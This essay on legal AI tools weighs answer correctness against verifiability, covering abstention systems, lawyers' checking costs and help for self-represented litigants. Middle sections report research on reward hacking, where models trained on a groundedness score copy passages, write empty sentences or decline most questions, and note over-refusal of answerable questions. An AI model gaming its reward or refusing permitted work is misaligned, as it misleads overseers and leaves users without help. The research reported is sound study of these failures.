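Most legal questions can't be answered by calculation, so a tool also needs a way to stop when the support for its answer is too weak. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) checks every sentence of a draft before delivering it. A sentence passes if it cites a retrieved passage and is similar enough to it in wording or meaning. If any sentence fails, the model tries once more. If that attempt also fails, the system replies that the document doesn't contain enough information.

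Barua and colleagues developed their system for housing law. On 150 housing law questions, it wrongly refused only 1.8% of those it could have answered. On 50 questions about contract clauses, every citation pointed to a retrieved passage, but accuracy was 54%. The published rates imply that 25 of these questions had an answer in the contract, and that the system refused 14 of them even though its search had found the relevant text. It correctly refused 23 of the 25 that had no answer.

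The similarity check is also weak, because a sentence can pass if it shares as little as a tenth of its words with the cited passage. A false claim that a party has 30 days to appeal when a United States agency is involved could pass, since it would share most of its words with the rule that gives 60 days.

Demir measured the trade-off between wrong citations and unnecessary refusals more directly. In the test with missing holdings, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. Demir then accepted its choice only when a much cheaper model agreed, and sent the other items to a person. This cut wrong citations to 9.4%, but it raised unnecessary refusals, where an item went to a person even though the right holding was available, from 3.0% to 12.7% of all items.

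That is 90 fewer wrong citations and 97 more unnecessary reviews per 1,000 questions. If a review takes ten minutes, avoiding each wrong citation takes about 11 minutes of extra review. Demir had removed the right authority from 31% of the test items, and the trade would be less favourable in ordinary research if the right authority were missing less often there.

How cautious a tool should be depends on the harm a wrong answer would do. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, and suppose that a wrong answer costs k times as much as declining a right one. Answering is the better choice when

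k × (1 − p) < p, so p > k / (k + 1).

If giving a wrong answer is as harmful as withholding a right one, the tool should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to about 83% if a wrong answer is five times as harmful, and to about 91% if it is ten times as harmful (k = 10). Demir found that with k = 10, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half the items to a person. A lawyer preparing an appeal might accept that, but a self-represented litigant may have nobody to review those items.

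The formula also needs a reliable value for p, which chatbots' stated confidence does not provide. Ordinary training may make the problem worse. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing is always the best policy. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at recognising when they should decline.

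A tool can also become too cautious. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark on statutes, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to only 1.33% of questions when it had the full legal text, but it also declined questions that the text answered. Qwen 32B declined 4.45% and had the highest accuracy, at 86.06%.

Answering only in part avoids some of this loss, but a tool that deletes each sentence it can't support may delete an exception and keep the general rule. The shortened answer would then be fully grounded but wrong. It would be safer to replace the deleted sentence with a visible note that the tool couldn't confirm whether an exception applies.

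Letting a model omit citations can also make its answers harder to check. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested four models on Taiwanese law. When citations were optional, three of the models named a specific article in only about 5% of responses, while their choice of answers changed less. Most of their responses still appealed to authority, but in vague terms such as "under the Civil Code", which don't tell a reader which article to look up.

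### Training for answers that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In the best-known attempt, a 2024 OpenAI experiment with school maths problems, researchers rewarded a strong "prover" model for correct solutions that a weaker "verifier" model accepted. They also trained the prover to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, so that the verifier could learn to spot them. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this training made the solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

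This made the prover less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second model rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. The solutions became clearer and the system's accuracy didn't fall, but the experiment didn't measure whether people caught more mistakes.

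Training a model to make its mistakes easy to find is harder in law, because developers need to know which answers are wrong. A question about an appeal deadline has a right answer, so a developer could train a model to explain its answer in a way that exposes mistakes. On a disputed question, the only training signal may be lawyers' opinions, and the model could learn to persuade the lawyers.

Heydari and Leowald want to use their formal checker to generate rewards. They argue that a model couldn't game the checker, because it can reward only what it has certified. But a program that calculates deadlines wrongly by one day could still earn the full reward if the tests included only letters that arrive on 29 January. Heydari and Leowald would also compare the translation with the statute and add corrections from experts, which should catch some of these errors.

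### What a model learns from a groundedness score

Training that rewards citations without checking them could teach a model to invent sources. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up. If training instead rewards only sentences that the sources support, a model can still raise its score without getting better at using its sources.

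In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with such a reward on general questions. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that an automatic checker judged to be supported by the retrieved passages. They also tried to prevent copying, either by penalising it directly or by penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Questions declined | Answers containing the expected facts |
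|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Groundedness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the plain reward, groundedness was almost perfect, but the penalty for copying made the model decline most questions. Many of the sentences it did write were uninformative. For example, "The song was released", in answer to a question about a song, needs no evidence beyond the question.

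The model copied because copying raises its score. In one set of human-labelled answers, the sources supported 98.1% of copied sentences and 87.8% of sentences the model had written itself. At those rates, an answer with half its sentences copied would score about 93% on average, and a fully copied answer would score 98.1%, a gain of about five points even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

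Copying can be useful in law because the exact words of a statute often matter. But a client usually needs to know how the rule applies to their own case, and a 14-word answer has little room for exceptions. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Thomson Reuters, tested several automatic measures of groundedness, including one based on how many 21-character strings an answer shares with its sources. That measure may help detect unsupported text in a finished answer, but training a model to score well on it would directly reward quotation.

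A reward can also be designed to favour grounded answers over correct ones. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* ranks pairs of answers to train a scoring model. If the retrieved text contains the answer, it ranks them by support first and correctness second, so a fully supported wrong answer ranks above a partly supported right one. If the text doesn't contain the answer, a refusal ranks above any attempt, even a correct one.

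The scoring models also had trouble separating quality from length, because refusals tend to be short and complete answers long. When the researchers rewrote the training examples to have similar lengths, one model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer rose from 66.0% to 84.9%. They haven't tested whether this scoring model can be used to train a tool to write better legal answers.

Pham and colleagues' solution is to reward only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add information beyond the question, and that the passages support. Across 20 combinations of models and datasets, this typically cut the share of the model's own sentences that lacked support by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. AI judges rated the answers about as good overall as the untrained model's. None of these datasets tested legal research. The method would also still give full credit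 to an accurate paraphrase of the 30-day rule when the right answer is 60 days.

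## How should a practitioner weigh correctness against verifiability?

However a developer trains a tool, the lawyer using it still has to decide how much of its output to check. Checking takes time, and lawyers usually use the tool to save time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) predicts that as AI helps lawyers work faster, they will have a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value will often be negligible. His reasons are that a model has no built-in link to the facts, that users can't see how it reaches its answers, and that lawyers must not mislead a court.

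Abogacía Española (2025), the website of the Spanish bar, writes the idea as a formula:

net value of using AI = efficiency − verification cost

Hardly anyone would dispute subtracting the effort of checking from the time saved, but the prediction that this effort rises with the time saved is doubtful. Yuvaraj himself calls it a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*. He reasons that mistakes harm clients more as lawyers come to trust AI more, which makes checking more important. This doesn't show that checking takes longer, because the time needed to read a cited page doesn't depend on how quickly the tool found it.

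### Is checking an extra cost?

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and each other's drafts. It argues that AI makes the lawyer an editor rather than an author, and that editing is faster. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no timing data, relies on dated studies and judges the technology by chatbots that nobody should use for legal research.

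The article is right that only the extra checking counts against AI, since a lawyer who researches a brief by hand also has to read the cases. But it also says that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, and that firms pass old arguments from junior to junior with the citations still attached. If so, a lawyer who starts reading every case will spend more time than before, though they should have been reading them already.

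A practitioner who commented on the article says AI creates a new kind of checking for lawyers. They may have to search for cases that don't exist, which doesn't happen with textbooks and case indexes, and it can take a while to be sure that a case isn't there. The commenter adds that lawyers also have to look for what the AI left out, and concludes that the paradox holds in many situations but not all.

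### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a tool drafts a brief with 40 citations. For each citation, a lawyer takes one minute to confirm that the case exists and six minutes to read the cited page.

40 × (1 + 6) = 280 minutes, or 4 hours 40 minutes

If the same brief would take 20 hours by hand, including the research and reading, the tool has to save more than 4 hours 40 minutes elsewhere. A lawyer who needs 10 hours to instruct the tool and edit its draft will finish in 14 hours 40 minutes and save over five hours. A lawyer who needs 16 hours will take 40 minutes longer than by hand.

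These figures assume that every citation passes. If four fail and each takes half an hour to replace, checking takes another two hours. Six minutes is enough to compare a page with a sentence, but often not enough to find out whether later courts still follow the case. In Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, the lawyer Stephen Embry guesses that checking 25 citations could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes each. At that pace, 40 citations would take nearly 13 hours, and even the faster lawyer would lose time.

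Citing fewer cases is an easy way to shorten the check. At seven minutes each, 25 citations take just under three hours. But competition with the other side may make it hard to cite fewer. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that success in litigation often depends on whether a lawyer's work is better than the other side's. If AI makes both sides more productive, each may do more work. A brief that grows to 80 citations to keep up with the opponent's would take over nine hours to check.

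### What the timing studies show

The best timing data come from law students. The first randomised trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* tested two newer tools, the retrieval tool Vincent AI and OpenAI's o1-preview, and found that they improved quality as well as speed. The preprint covered 127 students, and in five of the six tasks Vincent AI cut the time by 14% to 37% and o1-preview by 12% to 28% (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025).

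On a 20-hour brief, Vincent AI's range would mean saving 2.8 to 7.4 hours. A lawyer who then spent 4 hours 40 minutes checking would need a saving of about 23% to break even, which is near the middle of that range. The comparison is rough because the students' times already include whatever checking they chose to do. They didn't check everything, since the work they handed in contained three hallucinations with Vincent AI and 11 with o1-preview.

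Editing with AI also carries risks. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial with about 100 students in which AI improved their synthesis of legal materials by 50% to 70%. But when the students used AI to revise their memos at the end, some who had written strong memos made them worse.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that consists mostly of checking. When a debt collector sues and the defendant doesn't respond, a court can grant judgment by default, but its staff must first confirm that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case, and the average file is about 55 pages long. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

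They then built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the quotation or table it relies on in the original file. Before the assistant writes its explanation, a conventional program confirms that the quoted text is in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on average, per requirement.

The assistant saved the most time where students had to search several pages for a particular fact. For example, it cut the time spent on the requirement covering the date of the last payment and the four-year limit for suing by 34%, and raised accuracy from 78% to 88%. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the 18% time saving on that task could have been due to chance.

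The trial is good evidence that a checkable answer can save time even when someone checks it. It's less clear how much the checking improved accuracy. On the payment date, the assistant alone was 87% accurate, and the students improved on that by only about one percentage point. Across all the requirements, they caught most of its mistakes. If they also caught most of its mistakes on the payment date, they must have overruled nearly as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. The task was also easier to check than legal research, because all the evidence was in one file.

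Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Seeing where to look helped these readers more than reading the AI's account.

### Relying on a tool's record

Lawyers could skip much of this checking if they knew a tool was reliable enough. They already do this in eDiscovery, where software sorts the documents in a lawsuit. Williams notes that courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, some of whom work for the review-software company Relativity, describe statistical methods for measuring how complete and accurate such a review is.

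Suppose the software sorts 100,000 documents and marks 10,000 as relevant. The lawyers read 500 of those and find that 400 are relevant, so precision is about 80% and the software has found about 8,000 relevant documents. They also read 1,000 of the 90,000 it rejected and find that 10, or 1%, are relevant, which suggests that it missed about 900.

recall = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 900) ≈ 90%

With samples of this size, the true recall could be from about 83% to 95%. But the lawyers have read 1,500 documents instead of 100,000, and they can tell the court roughly how much the software missed.

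According to Williams, this works because the collection is fixed, lawyers can establish the right answer for a sample at a reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, so nobody expects the software to find every document. An AI-written brief differs in all three respects. No two briefs are the same, checking one can take as much work as writing it, and one invented case is a serious failure however accurate the tool is on average.

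Williams goes too far when he says that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents. Researchers can measure how often a tool fails across many documents of the same kind, as Worledge and colleagues did with their assistant. But they needed three people to label each case, and their results cover only seven requirements in one type of lawsuit. A lawyer can't assume that a tool tested on short documents will work on long ones, or that a tool built for one state's law will work in another. Models also change, sometimes without a new version name.

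A lawyer's own tests will usually be too small to show that a tool's error rate is low. If a tool answers 50 test questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the lawyer would need about 300 correct answers in a row. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 50 hours, and the result would apply only to similar questions. Yet Williams reports that New York guidance tells legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates. It would make much more sense for researchers to run such tests once and publish the results, as Williams proposes.

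### Five options when checking is expensive

When nobody has measured a tool's error rate on a task and checking the output is expensive, Williams gives a lawyer five options:

1. Decline the task.
2. Do the work without the tool.
3. Break the task into parts, and use the tool only for the parts that it does reliably and that the lawyer can check.
4. Use the tool and verify everything, even if that means redoing the work.
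5. Verify what is possible, accept the remaining risk, and sign.

He rules out using the output without review. Declining the task may leave the client without help, and verifying everything may remove the reason for using the tool. A lawyer short of time may be tempted to verify only part of the output, but remains liable for whatever they didn't check.

Breaking the task into parts is usually the best choice. For the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, a tool could find the rules that might apply, the lawyer could confirm who the parties are and when the court entered judgment, and a simple program could count the days. The assistant in Los Angeles similarly gives a separate recommendation and quotation for each requirement. But the parts may not cover the exception that matters, so one of them has to be a search for other rules that might apply, and the lawyer shouldn't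 leave that search to the tool alone.

### Five tasks compared

How much to check also depends on what happens if a mistake gets through and what the person would do without an answer.

| Task | Who can check, and at what cost | If a mistake gets through | If the tool gives no answer | What should weigh more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed brief | The signer, in about seven minutes per citation | Sanctions, or a lost argument | The lawyer does the research by hand | Verifiability |
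| Internal memo | A colleague, in about an hour for the main citations | Bad advice, or a false citation that later reaches a court | The research starts more slowly | Verifiability for the main points, correctness for the background |
| Bulk contract review | A team, by reading a sample | Usually a minor missed clause, occasionally an expensive one | The team can read only some of the contracts, or pays far more | Correctness, if someone has measured it |
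| Limitation deadline | A lawyer with the rule and the dates, in minutes | The client may lose the claim for good | The lawyer looks up the rule | Verifiability |
| Help for a self-represented litigant | Often nobody | A lost case, or an order to pay costs | Often the person does nothing and loses | Correctness |

Even if a tool has an excellent record, its citations need to be checked before a brief is filed. If each citation independently has a 99% chance of being sound, a brief with 40 citations has about a one in three chance of containing a bad one. The lawyer also has to give the judge a source for each point, so even an accurate tool would save much less time if it gave no pinpoint citations.

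An internal memo leaves more room for judgment. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) makes the general point that checking takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. If only eight of a memo's 40 citations decide what the lawyer will advise, checking just those takes 56 minutes instead of 280. The rest still need some caution. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which had access to a small set of relevant briefs, and found problems in 66% of the answers. If someone later copies the memo's unchecked citations into a brief, they may also assume that a colleague has already read the cases. Marking whether anyone has opened each citation would prevent this.

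Bulk contract review is the closest of the five to eDiscovery. Suppose a company wants to know which of its 5,000 supplier contracts let the supplier leave if the company changes owners. When the tool quotes a clause, a reviewer can quickly check whether it gives the supplier that right. But if the tool misses a clause, there is no quotation to check, so the team has to read a sample of the contracts that the tool passed over. Because an average can hide one very expensive miss, the team should also read the most valuable contracts in full.

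A limitation deadline has to be right, and checking it is the cheapest way for a lawyer to make sure. Suppose a claim is worth $200,000 and a lawyer who costs $300 an hour takes 15 minutes to check the deadline an AI tool gives. The check costs $75, so it pays for itself if it prevents one missed deadline in about 2,700 answers. Few tools have been shown to be accurate enough to justify skipping the check.

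Courts and tribunals can be strict about deadlines. In *Ms Stephanie Ehioze v Elysium Healthcare Limited*, a British healthcare assistant whose job ended on 31 October 2024 filed her claim on 24 February 2025. After a hearing on whether it was too late, the Employment Tribunal dismissed her unfair dismissal claim. Nothing indicates that AI played a part, but a tool that got such a deadline wrong could lead to the same outcome.

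HRD's *FWC slams AI-generated application after ChatGPT-drafted dismissal claim* describes an Australian worker who followed ChatGPT's advice. He filed almost two and a half years after his job ended, and the Fair Work Commission refused him an extension and called the proceedings "hopeless". He may have first consulted ChatGPT after the deadline, in which case its advice led him to make a pointless application but didn't cause him to lose the claim.

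### Who can look up the law?

The estimate of seven minutes per citation applies only if the reader can open every case. A law firm with a commercial database usually can. Free American collections have gaps, so someone who relies on them may have to pay for some searches. If four of the 40 cases in a brief are missing from those collections, confirming them at up to $100 per query could cost $400.

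Cost is one obstacle, and lack of awareness is another. Liu and colleagues cite decisions in which courts observed that people without a lawyer often don't know AI can invent cases, so they may not think to check. The researchers recommend wider public access to legal data and guidance on AI for these litigants.

In Canada, a free search on CanLII covers the first of the seven minutes for a recent case. The other six are still hard for a layperson, who has to make sense of the page, and better access doesn't help with that.

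Most people who ask AI about their own legal problems may not check the answers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI this way, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked a Reddit community to evaluate the advice before they acted on it. Far more accounts mentioned no checking, and people acted on the answer because it sounded like a lawyer's and was reassuring.

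These results don't give a detection rate, because people can check an answer without mentioning it in a post, and Reddit users aren't typical of all litigants. Comparing several models' answers is also a weaker check than it looks, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. For example, they could all give the general 30-day limit for appeals when the 60-day exception applies.

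### Does correctness matter more for people without a lawyer?

As the example of Tools A and B showed, people who never check a tool's answers are better off with the more accurate tool. On this argument, litigants who won't open any sources should use the most accurate tool available, even if it cites nothing.

The argument is strongest for people who would otherwise do nothing. Worledge and colleagues report that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of American debt collection defendants lose by default, although many of the lawsuits have no merit and responding isn't complicated. For these defendants, a tool that correctly tells them to respond, and by when, could be very valuable even if its citation is useless. If the tool gets the date wrong, many will be no worse off than if they had never asked. A wrong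 answer does more harm to someone who would otherwise have gone to a legal aid clinic and received the right one.

One reply is that litigants can't tell which tool is the most accurate. Curl and colleagues describe legal services as "credence goods", whose quality is hard to judge even after receiving them. A litigant who loses may never find out whether the advice was bad or the case was hopeless. Without published error rates, an accurate tool looks the same as a merely persuasive one, so someone with legal training has to test them. Testing is much easier if the answers show their sources.

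The other reply is that someone else may be able to check the answer. A clinic volunteer can confirm a deadline in a few minutes if the answer names the exact rule, but has to research the question if the answer gives only a number of days. Litigants, like lawyers, also need legal authority to show the judge.

These are good reasons to include sources, but they don't help a litigant who has nobody to ask and has to act today. For that litigant, correctness should weigh more than verifiability. The people who build, fund or recommend the tool should do the checking that the litigant can't, and publish how often the tool gets common questions right.

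A tool can also give advice that is safe even if nobody checks it. Suppose a user asks about the deadline on the tenth day after the judgment, without saying whether the opponent is a government agency. The tool can recommend filing within 30 days of the judgment, which meets both the 30-day and the 60-day limit. If the user asks on the fortieth day, the tool should prompt the user to identify the opponent before suggesting that time has run out.

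American law may discourage companies from building tools that ask such questions. In most states, only lawyers may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Curl and colleagues describe how the non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people respond to debt lawsuits in New York. The state's check-box response form includes legal concepts such as "laches" (an unreasonable delay in suing). Upsolve won a court order protecting it from the state's rules on unauthorised legal practice, but an appeals court overturned the order. How these rules apply to AI is still unclear. A cautious company therefore has a reason to state only the general 30-day rule and tell the user to see a lawyer, even though a question about the opponent would have led to the right answer.
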